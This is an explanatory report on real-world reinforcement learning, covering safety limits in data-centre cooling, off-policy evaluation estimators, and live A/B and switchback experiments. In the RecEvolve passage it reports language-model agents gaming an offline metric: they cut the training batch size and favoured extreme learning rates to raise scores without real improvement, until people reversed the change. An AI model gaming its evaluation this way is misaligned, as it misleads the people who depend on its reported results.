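Temperature sensors also caused trouble because their readings drift gradually and then jump when someone recalibrates them. BCOOLER learned to correct for one such error. A 45°F limit applied to the main sensor, but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor read 45°F. This is safe only if the main sensor is accurate, because a filter can keep a drifting sensor's reading within its limit while the water is too warm.

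### Limits that nobody had written down

Luo and colleagues identified 59 limits on commands and 24 on sensor readings by working with facility managers and Trane. The managers could usually recognize a violation, but they had never needed to list every limit in mathematical form. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through several nested maximums and minimums, and some of those quantities could change over time.

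Individually sensible limits sometimes conflicted, so in some steps no candidate action satisfied all of them and the agent had nothing to recommend. The fallback controller kept the building cool, but the engineers had to find the conflict and decide with Trane which limit to relax. They found other errors by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the incumbent controller. Several times the incumbent had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers violated them.

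The filter guarantees only the constraints that engineers put into it, which they kept revising during this project. They also needed to check the data, because some sensors used different units from the limits. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the incumbent, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out harm that nobody thought to define as a violation.

### Google's data centres

BCOOLER grew out of earlier work on Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor data to predict power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. Human operators checked the recommendations and carried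 them out.

Evans and Gao report a 40 percent reduction in cooling energy and a 15 percent reduction in overhead, meaning all energy not used by the computers. If a building's ratio of total energy to computing energy were 1.12, cutting the overhead of 0.12 by 15 percent would bring the ratio to about 1.10. The published evidence is a chart of one typical test day, when the ratio fell after operators turned the recommendations on and rose after they turned them off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40 percent figure later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

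Operators found that carrying out an earlier system's recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controlled the cooling directly, with new settings every five minutes. It eliminated actions in which it had low confidence, and both the cloud software and the local control system checked the rest. If the agent violated a limit or an operator intervened, conventional rules took over gradually to avoid a sudden change in the plant. Google also restricted the agent to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings.

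Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 percent better nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. However, weather, computing load and new equipment can also affect a comparison with past performance. The BCOOLER trial found smaller savings but is much stronger evidence, because both controllers ran the same plant in the same months.

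Sources disagree about whether Google's systems count as reinforcement learning. Evans and Gao never use the term. Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in the 2018 system. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls Google's system reinforcement learning without reservation. Rawat counts BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but doesn't apply the term to Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

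The boundary between reinforcement learning and model-predictive control is not sharp. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) describe their method in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* as reinforcement learning "in the wild". Their agent regulated temperature and airflow on the server floor of a large data centre after a few hours of exploration. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), it learned a linear model of how fan speeds and water flow affected conditions, then used it to plan ahead.

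The 2016 system has the weakest claim to being called reinforcement learning, since its networks made predictions and people took the actions. The 2018 system took actions itself and learned from a growing set of data. BCOOLER does the same, and Luo and colleagues describe the process as a form of policy iteration, which repeatedly estimates the value of the current policy and then improves it. Luo and colleagues, whose company built both systems, say the two algorithms are similar. This supports calling the 2018 system reinforcement learning, though Rawat is right that Google has not published the details. BCOOLER's predictions cover only 15 minutes, and nobody compared it with a version that considered just the next five. Its savings are therefore better evidence for using learned predictions with careful limits than for planning far ahead.

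### Field results from other plants

A later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Two other data-centre projects do report results from live operation, one with a simulator and one without.

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes buildings cooled with outdoor air, in which the agent controls a single setpoint, the amount of air that the fans supply. This makes them easier to simulate than a plant with several chillers. In training, a physics-based simulator starts from recorded conditions and tests different airflow settings, and the policy learns to reproduce the best ones. The simulator can also generate conditions that the building has not yet had. In a pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre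 region, Meta reports average reductions of 20 percent in fan energy and 4 percent in water use, with temperatures always within their limits. The company doesn't explain how it calculated the averages, so they are hard to compare with BCOOLER's.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on logs and tested it in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, and the policy sets each unit's fan speed and the opening of its cold-water valve. The logs came from conventional controllers and covered a narrow range of actions. To learn more from this limited data, the researchers built the room's layout into the network and required its predictions to be consistent forwards and backwards in time, as the laws of physics suggest they should be.

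The researchers handled temperature limits with penalties in the reward. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

The penalty is about 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The agent therefore has a reason to cool the room before it reaches the limit, but the penalty does not guarantee that the room will stay below it. As a further precaution, the data centre's operator let the policy control only four units at first, then six, then all of them. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024.

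The policy reduced the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 percent compared with the existing PID controllers. It did this mostly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly more. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10 percent slower cuts its power by 27 percent. But the reported measure covers only the air-cooling units and leaves out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water, which may have used more energy as a result.

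The comparison is also less rigorous than BCOOLER's. The PID figures come from parts of two days in May, while the policy controlled all the units only in runs between September and November. Zhan and colleagues matched the periods by server load. In a longer test, the policy ran four units for 14 days, then the PID controllers ran them for another 14. The policy used less energy across all server loads, but a single changeover controls for other changes less well than daily alternation does. The operator helped fund the work, and some of its employees are coauthors.

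For riskier comparisons, Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and lowered the temperature limit to 22°C. They ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their policy never exceeded the limit, but conservative Q-learning controlled temperature poorly. Conservative Q-learning penalizes actions that the logs do not support, but an action that is common in the logs can still let a room overheat.

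Evidence from other kinds of plant is more limited. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes DeepThermal, which learned from operating records how to control combustion in thermal power stations. Each of its live experiments lasted 60 to 90 minutes, compared with three months at each of BCOOLER's sites.

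## Estimating a new policy's value before launch

The operator in Zhan and colleagues' trial limited the damage a bad policy could do by letting it control four cooling units before the rest. An online service can similarly test a policy on a small share of its users, but it often has more candidate policies than it can test. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that advertising platforms therefore apply off-policy evaluation to their logs to weed out harmful policies and choose which of the others to test live.

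Suppose a shop's website shows each visitor one of two banners and earns a reward of 1 for a click. The logging policy shows banner A to 90 percent of visitors and B to 10 percent. A new policy would show A to 20 percent and B to 80 percent. Unknown to the shop, 5 percent of visitors click on A and 10 percent click on B, so the true values are

logging policy: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055

new policy: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09

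The new policy would earn nearly two-thirds more clicks, but the shop has to estimate that gain from 1,000 logged visits. In a typical log, 900 visitors saw A and 45 clicked, while 100 saw B and 10 clicked.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Teams often judge a new model by how well it predicts logs they kept out of training. This measures its accuracy on actions the old policy chose. The new policy will choose other actions, and the model may be much worse at predicting their outcomes.

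Two models of the banners show the problem. The error column gives the average squared distance from the true click rates, with each banner counted as often as it appears in the logs:

| | Click rate of A | Click rate of B | Error on the logs | Implied value of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Model 1 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.00016 | 0.058 |
| Model 2 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.00020 | 0.093 |

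Model 1 predicts the logs better because it is exactly right about A, which makes up 90 percent of the logs. But the new policy mostly shows B, so Model 1's estimate misses nearly all of the improvement, while Model 2's is close to the true value.

Scores on held-out data also depend on how researchers set up the test. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) varied how they filtered the data and which items the recommenders had to choose from, and found that no design was best throughout.

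### Four estimators

The direct method fits a reward model to the logs and uses it to predict the results of the new policy's choices:

value ≈ average over logged visits of Σ π(a | x) × r̂(x, a)

Here x is what the system knows about the visitor, π(a | x) is the new policy's probability of action a, and r̂ is the predicted reward. The last column of the table above shows this calculation. The direct method doesn't need a record of the logging probabilities, and its estimates are fairly stable, but they are biased wherever the reward model is wrong about actions that the new policy favours. Malmir and colleagues point out that this bias can differ between candidates, so the method can rank them in the wrong order.

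Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no reward model. "Propensity" is another name for the logging probability. The method applies the importance weights used in training to the logged rewards:

value ≈ (1/n) × Σ w × r, where w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

The weight is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for A and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for B. The estimate from the typical log is (45 × 0.22 + 10 × 8)/1,000 = 0.09, which is exactly the true value.

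However, ten clicks on B supply 80 of the 90 weighted clicks. If 13 people had happened to click on B, the estimate would have been 0.114. Across many such logs the standard error is about 0.025, compared with 0.009 for showing the new policy to 1,000 real visitors. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 6,444 ≈ 155

The 1,000 logged visits are worth about 155 visits under the new policy.

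As in training, weighting cannot make up for actions that the logging policy never took. If the shop had always shown A, every weight would be 0.2, and about 50 clicks would give an estimate of 0.01. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because equal weights give the maximum value of 1,000. The average weight would reveal it, because it would be 0.2, and Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* that it should be close to 1.

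Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

value ≈ Σ w × r / Σ w

Suppose that, by chance, 120 visitors saw B and 880 saw A, and both groups clicked at their usual rates. Ordinary IPS gives 0.106 because the log contains too many records with a weight of 8. The weights add up to 1,156, and dividing by that total brings the estimate back to 0.092. This self-normalised estimate has some bias in small samples. If a log of 20 visits contains no showings of B, which happens about 12 percent of the time, the estimate is A's click rate.

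In large samples, subtracting a well-chosen constant from the rewards before weighting them, and adding it back afterwards, works at least as well as self-normalising the weights. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, in such samples, self-normalising is equivalent to subtracting a constant that is usually not the best one.

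The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and uses weighted logs to correct the reward model's errors:

value ≈ direct estimate + (1/n) × Σ w × (r − r̂(x, a))

Model 1's direct estimate is 0.058. It predicts 6 clicks from the 100 showings of B, but there were 10. The 4 extra clicks give a correction of 8 × 4/1,000 = 0.032, which brings the total to 0.09.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only the reward model or the logging probabilities to be right, not both. Suppose an engineer recorded B's logging probability as 0.05 instead of 0.1. B's weight doubles to 16, and IPS gives 0.169. With an accurate reward model, the doubly robust estimate is still 0.09, because the model has no systematic errors for the weights to magnify. With Model 1 and the wrong probability, the doubly robust estimate is 0.122.

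Doubly robust estimation doesn't always reduce the noise much. In the banner example, even a perfect reward model would cut the standard error only from 0.025 to 0.024, because most of the variation in clicks is random. Gupta and colleagues note that plain IPS sometimes does better in practice.

### Logs without usable probabilities

Many systems always choose the option with the highest score. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon et al., 2025) shows that when both the old and new policies do this in advertising auctions, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) can never estimate the new policy's value as higher than the old one's. IPS gives each logged ad a weight of 1 if the new policy would also have chosen it and 0 otherwise, so the estimate leaves out any clicks the new policy would get by choosing different ads.

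An ad wins an auction if it outscores its strongest rival, whose score varies between auctions. Yeom and colleagues estimate the distribution of that score and use it to approximate each logged ad's probability under each policy. They then apply self-normalised IPS with a cap on the largest weights. This makes the calculation possible but adds no evidence about ads that nobody saw.

Malmir and colleagues at Meta have a related problem. Several ranking models, an auction and various business rules together decide which ad appears, and nobody records the overall probability of an ad being shown. They train a classifier to guess which policy produced each combination of user and ad. If the classifier estimates that a combination is four times as likely to come from a candidate policy as from the logging policy, the combination gets a weight of 4. They use these weights to train one reward model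 that concentrates on the ads the candidates would show.

### Ten steps instead of one

When a policy makes a series of decisions, the weight for the whole series is the product of the weights for each decision. In the banner example, the average squared weight is 6.44, so 1,000 logged records are as informative as about 1,000/6.44 ≈ 155 records collected under the new policy. For a session of ten such decisions, each independent of the others, the average squared weight is 6.44¹⁰, or about 124 million. The shop would need roughly that many logged sessions to learn as much as it would from one session under the new policy.

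A smaller change is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy shows B to 15 percent of visitors instead of 10, the average squared weight is 1.028 for one decision and 1.32 for ten, so 1,000 ten-step sessions are still about as informative as 760 collected under the new policy.

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance of the estimate by weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point. This helps with rewards early in a session, but the last reward is still weighted by every choice in the session.

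Fitted-Q evaluation avoids multiplying weights by extending the direct method to sequences. It trains a value function towards the target

r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the sum covers the actions available there. Q-learning would use the best next action, whereas this target averages over the new policy's own choices. The resulting values describe the policy that the team wants to evaluate, provided the logs contain the states it would reach.

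### Covering actions and covering states

Rawat tests these methods in a simulated shop that offers each of 40 successive customers one of six discounts, from nothing to 25 percent. Customers compare the offer with the average discount so far. Frequent discounts therefore make later customers less likely to buy at any given price, and the best of the six candidate policies is to charge full price. (For the test, the fixed-price candidates also explored occasionally.)

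Rawat created three logs of 500 episodes each. The first came from a policy that chose every discount at random, and the second from the incumbent, which maximized immediate profit but explored at a rate of 30 percent. In the third, each episode came from one of seven past policies: the six fixed discounts and the incumbent, all with some exploration. The table shows the rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) between the candidates' estimated and true values, averaged over ten runs.

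| Source of the log | Fitted-Q evaluation | Doubly robust | Per-decision importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Incumbent | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

With random discounts, fitted-Q evaluation did not rank the six policies usefully. The policy it picked was worse than the best one by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.20 for a policy picked at random. With the log from several past policies, the gap fell to 0.04.

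The random log contained thousands of examples of each discount, but it did not cover the states needed for the evaluation. When a shop chooses its discounts at random, the average soon settles in the middle, so customers never come to expect full price. The full-price policy spent 75 percent of its time at average discounts lower than 99 percent of those in the random log. Fitted-Q evaluation had to extrapolate to those states, and it undervalued the best policy by 0.23, when the best and worst candidates differed by only 0.34. The seven past policies had each kept to its own discount for a whole episode, so their logs covered the full range.

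Importance sampling failed for a different reason. After 40 decisions, the 500 random episodes were worth about 1.5 episodes of a typical candidate.

The mixed log from past policies had an advantage because four of the six candidates closely resembled policies that had produced it, and a shop with such a log has already tried most of its options. But the mixed log also improved the estimate for a candidate it did not contain, a policy trained with conservative Q-learning. Fitted-Q evaluation overestimated that policy's value by 0.17 with the random log and underestimated it by only 0.01 with the mixed log. A company planning to evaluate policies offline therefore has a good reason to keep logs from its old policies, along with the probabilities of their choices.

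### Estimating the difference between two policies

A company deciding whether to launch a policy doesn't need to know its exact value, only whether it beats the incumbent. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference directly:

difference ≈ (1/n) × Σ [(π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)) / μ(a | x)] × r

If both estimates come from the same logs, they share some of their errors, and subtraction removes the shared part:

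Var(difference) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old)

This can help a lot with the cautious policy, whose true value of 0.0575 is only 0.0025 above the incumbent's. With 1,000 logs, IPS estimates that value with a standard error of 0.0077, too large to detect so small a gain. In the difference estimate, a click on A counts for −0.06 and a click on B for 0.5. Both policies show A to most visitors, but clicks on A now have almost no influence, so the standard error falls to 0.0016. For the bolder policy, which shows B to 80 percent of visitors, the standard error falls only from 0.025 to 0.023.

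Offline comparisons can therefore sometimes be more accurate than live ones. Showing each policy to 1,000 real visitors would give an estimate of the cautious policy's advantage with a standard error of 0.010, because the two groups' errors are independent. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) found the same effect over 10,000 simulated trials with two fairly similar policies. Comparing average rewards in an A/B test picked the worse policy 27.49 percent of the time, while IPS on shared logs did so 9.05 percent of the time. IPS estimated each policy's value less accurately, but its errors tended to move both estimates in the same direction.

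In a deployed system, missing actions or wrong logging probabilities could easily remove this advantage. A live test has neither problem, and the difference formula can also improve its estimates. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that applying the formula to A/B test results never increases the variance, and reduces it when the two policies sometimes choose the same action and outcomes vary.

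### Confidence bounds as a launch rule

A cautious team can require evidence that the new policy is better, using a rule such as

launch if estimated difference − 1.645 × standard error > 0

If the errors are roughly normal, a policy no better than the incumbent passes at most 5 percent of the time. In the banner example, the bolder policy has an estimated advantage of 0.035 and a standard error of 0.023, so its lower bound is −0.002 and the shop wrongly rejects a policy that would bring in many more clicks. With 4,000 logged visits and the same click rates, the standard error halves, the lower bound rises to 0.016, and the policy passes.

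The rule is reliable only if the standard error is accurate. If the log happens to contain no showings of B, it also lacks the large weights that make the estimate uncertain, so the calculated error is far too small. Bounds for ranking policies can also depend on an assumed model of how people click. Gupta's method avoids this assumption and limits how far the new ranking can move from the production one.

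Training can also maximize the lower bound itself. Jeunen and Ustimenko tried this in two 14-day A/B tests on a short-video platform. A policy trained on a lower bound for its own value raised the platform's learned reward by 0.04 to 0.27 percent (95 percent confidence interval). One trained on a lower bound for its advantage over production raised it by 0.14 to 0.32 percent. The intervals overlap and the tests were separate, so the results don't establish that the second approach is better. Neither policy detectably changed retention.

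### How well offline estimates predict live results

Malmir and colleagues had unusually good data for checking their estimates, because Meta had already run five candidate ranking policies and the incumbent on live traffic. They estimated each policy's click rate from logs, then repeated the estimates on 50 random subsamples. Depending on the estimator, the policy with the highest estimate was actually the best one in 24 to 44 percent of the subsamples, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The best method combined their reweighted reward model with a doubly robust correction. In their simulator, the same method picked the best policy at least 90 percent of the time.

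Accurate value estimates did not guarantee good choices. IPS was off by 4 percent on average and the direct methods by 12 to 14 percent, but IPS tied for the worst record at picking the best candidate. The candidates were also nearly tied. By one estimate, the top two differed by 0.15 percent, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Errors that small matter little in a single launch, but mature platforms make many of their gains in steps of about that size.

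Malmir and colleagues also propose a rule for when to trust an offline choice. For each candidate, they estimate the share of its ads that the logs hardly cover. With enough data, other errors shrink towards zero, so the worst-case loss from a wrong choice is twice the largest such share. If that is more than the company can accept, it tests the candidates live. In the simulator, the share averaged 12 percent even where overlap was best, so the worst-case loss was 0.24 clicks per ad. A company following the rule would therefore send nearly everything to a live test, including many choices that offline evaluation would get right.

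Yeom and colleagues report better agreement at the South Korean internet company NAVER. In a single two-week A/B test of two click-prediction models, their offline estimate matched the direction of the daily difference on 13 of 14 days (92.9 percent), compared with 11 days (78.6 percent) for a simpler method. In their auction simulation, the method got every direction right, but all six alternatives beat the logging policy, and it could not rank them (the correlation was −0.11). NAVER now uses the scores to screen models and has blocked one from live testing because it scored low. This saved a test, but without one the company can't find out whether the score was wrong.

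Airbnb ran a larger set of comparisons, though it used live traffic as well as calculation. For each real search, the software worked out how another ranker would have ordered the listings. According to *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025), the results of 30 such experiments had a correlation of 0.65 with later A/B tests. That is useful for choosing what to test next, but it leaves more than half of the variation in the A/B results unexplained.

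*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares offline estimates, including fitted-Q evaluation, with A/B tests for four deployment decisions. The estimates and tests broadly agreed on the direction of the effects. But the team chose pairs of policies that live tests had already confirmed, so the comparison doesn't show how often the estimates would approve a policy that then fails.

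Even simple accuracy measures can be informative once a company has checked them against live results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) gave five groups of shoppers at the German retailer OTTO different versions of one recommender, across 26.5 million impressions. Their offline measure was recall, the share of cases in which the item a shopper clicked next was among the model's top 20. A 1 percent increase in recall was associated with 0.9 percent more clicks per impression but 0.2 percent fewer purchases per click. A second measure, recall multiplied by the share of those clicked top-20 items that shoppers ordered, predicted units sold. The versions differed only in how they balanced clicks against orders, so the same relationship might not hold for a recommender with a different design.

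### Optimizing against an estimate

An offline score becomes less reliable when a team searches for policies that maximize it. Suppose the shop scores 40 policies that are exactly as good as the incumbent, each with an independent standard error of 0.023. The highest scorer will appear better than the incumbent by about 0.05 on average, and there is an 87 percent chance that at least one policy will pass the launch rule. Estimates from the same logs share errors, so the real figures would probably be lower. Scoring the winner again on fresh logs removes this error, but it doesn't help if the policy scored well because of a flaw in the measure itself.

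*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents at Google that propose changes to a production recommender, write the code, train the model, and keep whatever improves the offline metrics. The recommender learns by picking out the right item for each user from all the items in the same training batch. In one session, the agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, and the scores rose because there were fewer wrong items to choose from, even though the recommender had not improved. People noticed the shortcut and reversed the change. When the agents had only short training runs, they also favoured extremely high learning rates, which raised the score within the time allowed.

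The agents' main session lasted about two days and included 41 experiments. It raised the main offline measure of ranking quality by 19.9 percent, and the winning model increased user satisfaction by 3.77 percent in a live A/B test. Pan and colleagues give no confidence interval, but the live result suggests that the changes were more than shortcuts to a higher offline score. They also note that offline tests often showed every metric improving together, whereas live experiments frequently involve trade-offs. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a separate system at YouTube, where agents use offline scores to select candidates and then judge them by the company's main business metrics in live A/B tests.

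## Measuring a policy in live experiments

An A/B test avoids most difficulties of off-policy evaluation because real users respond to the new policy's choices. A company assigns each user at random to the new policy or the incumbent, runs both for a week or more, and compares the average results. Holidays, weather and rival products affect both groups alike.

When a policy keeps learning, the company has to test the whole system that does the learning. Zhao and Schultzberg, in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, a 2026 account of Spotify's practice, give the example of a "Buy Now" button. An ordinary A/B test finds the version that works best on average, while a contextual bandit chooses a version for each shopper, based on details such as their cart and location. The company needs a separate experiment to find out whether the bandit works better than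 showing everyone the same button. Spotify therefore builds its bandits on its machine-learning systems, which can train and serve many kinds of model, and tests them on a separate experimentation platform. A bandit sends more people to whatever seems to be working, but the platform still decides at random who gets the bandit and who doesn't, regardless of what the bandit learns.

Before a launch, the company wants to know

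average result if everyone had the new policy − average result if everyone had the incumbent

but an A/B test compares two groups that exist side by side. The two differences match only if one user's result doesn't depend on which policy other users have. When it does, statisticians speak of interference.

### When both groups share the same drivers

A live experiment can overstate a policy's benefit when the test and control groups share a limited supply. Suppose that in one hour a city has 100 free drivers, each able to take one trip, and 200 people who want a ride. A ride-hailing company gives half of these people a new dispatch policy that claims drivers faster. Sixty of them get a car, compared with 40 in the control group, so the test shows a 50 percent improvement. But if everyone had the new policy, the city would still have only 100 rides. The policy only took drivers from the control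 group. Shared stock and advertising budgets can cause the same error. For example, if a shop sells its last kettle to someone in one group, it has none left for the other.

A switchback experiment gives the whole city one policy for a few hours, then the other. Here it would count 100 rides an hour under both and correctly find no difference. Its main weakness is carryover, in which one policy's effects last into the other's turn. Imagine a better policy that leaves drivers where the next riders will appear, and so completes 106 rides an hour when it runs continuously. For the first hour after each switch, the drivers are still where the previous policy left them:

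| Policy | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 106 | 106 | 104 |
| Incumbent | 106 | 100 | 100 | 102 |

The experiment measures a gain of two rides an hour when the true gain is six. Dropping the first hour of each window would fix this, and the BCOOLER trial dropped two hours for the same reason. Longer windows also reduce the error but leave fewer comparisons. A two-week test contains 112 three-hour windows and only 14 one-day windows.

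### Dispatching drivers at DiDi

DiDi's matching algorithm pairs drivers with riders every two seconds. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) gives the score for each possible pair, which has roughly this form:

chance that the trip goes ahead × (w₁ × fare + w₂ × change in location value − w₃ × pickup penalty)

A location's value is the agent's estimate of what a driver there will earn over the rest of the day. For example, a driver might choose between a fare of 12 to a quiet suburb, where expected later earnings are 30, and a fare of 10 to a station, where they are 35. If the fare and the location value count equally, then all else being equal, the station trip is worth more, at 45 compared with 42. The agent learns these values during the day, so fares count more in the morning and location values count more later.

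For two weeks, DiDi alternated this dispatcher every three hours with a conventional one that ignored where each trip would leave the driver:

| City | Calls (millions) | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Average, weighted by calls | – | +1.34% | +0.42% |

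Cities I and II account for 86 percent of the calls, so they largely determine the average. If every city counted equally, the income gain would be 0.58 percent. DiDi's researchers suspect that small cities have so few drivers and requests at any moment that a short-sighted match is usually good enough. The fall in completed requests in both small cities fits that explanation, but the results have no confidence intervals, so the fall could also be due to chance.

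The size of the overall gain is plausible. According to Rawat, an earlier DiDi dispatcher that used a neural network improved driver income and related measures by about 0.5 to 2 percent in A/B tests in several other cities.

### Two-hour switchbacks at DoorDash

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, also kept its existing optimizer, which assigns orders to couriers. It must balance fast delivery against batching, which means giving one courier several orders. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, describe an agent that adjusts this balance for each store about every 20 seconds by multiplying the weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. They trained it with a form of conservative Q-learning. To collect the data, they chose multipliers at random for two days in 0.5 percent of the company's regions,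 selecting a new set of regions every two hours. For two more days, they mixed random choices with those of the first trained policy.

The live experiment covered about 4,000 regions for two weeks. Every two hours, DoorDash randomly assigned about half of the regions to the agent and the rest to the usual fixed weight. That gives roughly 670,000 combinations of region and time window, compared with 560 combinations of city and window at DiDi. Wu and colleagues also reduced the noise with CUPED, a method that removes the part of each result that earlier data could have predicted. The effects in this table include that adjustment:

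| Measure | Usual level | Effect of the agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batched deliveries | 47.52% | +0.495 percentage points | < 0.001 |
| Courier time from acceptance to drop-off | 1,163 seconds | −1.26 seconds | 0.019 |
| Courier waiting time | 277 seconds | −0.86 seconds | 0.004 |
| Time from order to delivery | 1,956 seconds | +0.97 seconds | 0.264 |
| Deliveries at least 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 percentage points | 0.237 |

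A saving of 1.26 seconds is only 0.11 percent of a courier's time on a delivery, but over a million deliveries it adds up to 350 hours.

The last two rows are guardrail metrics, measures that should not get worse even if the main ones improve. DoorDash also monitored cancellations and carryover. A guardrail result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the policy did no harm. The 95 percent confidence interval for delivery time, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 0.7 seconds faster to 2.7 seconds slower, which is reassuring for a 33-minute delivery. In a small experiment, a result that is also not significant could be consistent with a delay of several minutes. Teams therefore do better to decide in advance how much harm they would accept, then check that the whole interval stays below that limit.

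Some interference may remain, because couriers near a boundary can work in two regions that are running different policies.

### When both policies learn from the same data

A/B tests of recommenders can also suffer from interference through shared training data. Many companies train the new and old algorithms on data from all users, so each learns from what the other tried. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

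A live experiment can favor the worse algorithm. Suppose people watch one video for 5 minutes on average and another for 6, but by chance the first few viewers of the better video leave early. A greedy algorithm, which always shows the video with the best record so far, may never show the better one again. An exploring algorithm that picks at random 10 percent of the time soon corrects the mistake.

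| Algorithm | Running alone | In an A/B test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.00 minutes | 6.00 minutes |
| Exploring | 5.95 minutes | 5.95 minutes |

In the test, the greedy algorithm learns from the other group's exploration without giving up any short-term reward to explore. It performs better, so the company launches it for everyone, which ends the exploration it was learning from.

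Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that a test ranks the worse algorithm first when a greedy algorithm shares data with any of several standard exploring algorithms. Over a long test, the greedy algorithm's true disadvantage grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the test shows it slightly ahead. If the worse algorithm's flaw is that it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly. The proofs concern simple bandits in which each option's average reward stays fixed, so they don't establish how often tests go wrong on real platforms.

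There is field evidence that data from one group affects the other. Brennan and colleagues analysed an experiment on a large recommender that assigned whole countries either to the existing algorithm or to one that promoted recently published content. In countries that kept the existing algorithm, people also engaged more with the promoted content if their past viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that got the new algorithm.

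In a live experiment, each algorithm can be trained only on its own group's data, so that neither learns from the other's. But if the new algorithm serves 5 percent of users and the incumbent serves the rest, the new one has one-nineteenth as much data and may perform worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe a fairer test that compares two groups of equal size and excludes all other users, who get the incumbent. Both algorithms still learn from less data than they would after a launch. YouTube's exploration test reduced this problem by adding data from the other 90 percent of users to both training sets.

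Another option is to assign each cluster of people with similar tastes to a single algorithm, as the country experiment did. Data from one cluster then has less influence on recommendations in another, but some influence remains and there are fewer units to compare.

### Effects that appear after the test ends

Some benefits take longer to appear than most tests last. The advantage of Kuaishou's retention agent took about 100 days to level off. A switchback can't measure such an effect, because the same people experience both policies. The company has to keep users in separate groups for months, and even then it can miss benefits that reach both groups.

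Exploration often benefits the control group too. If a recommender shows unknown videos, some become popular, and every user can see them later. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) deals with this by randomly dividing the videos as well as the users. Each group sees only its own share of the catalogue, so a video that becomes popular under one policy cannot help the other. Researchers then count how many videos in each share attract an audience within seven days and within three months.

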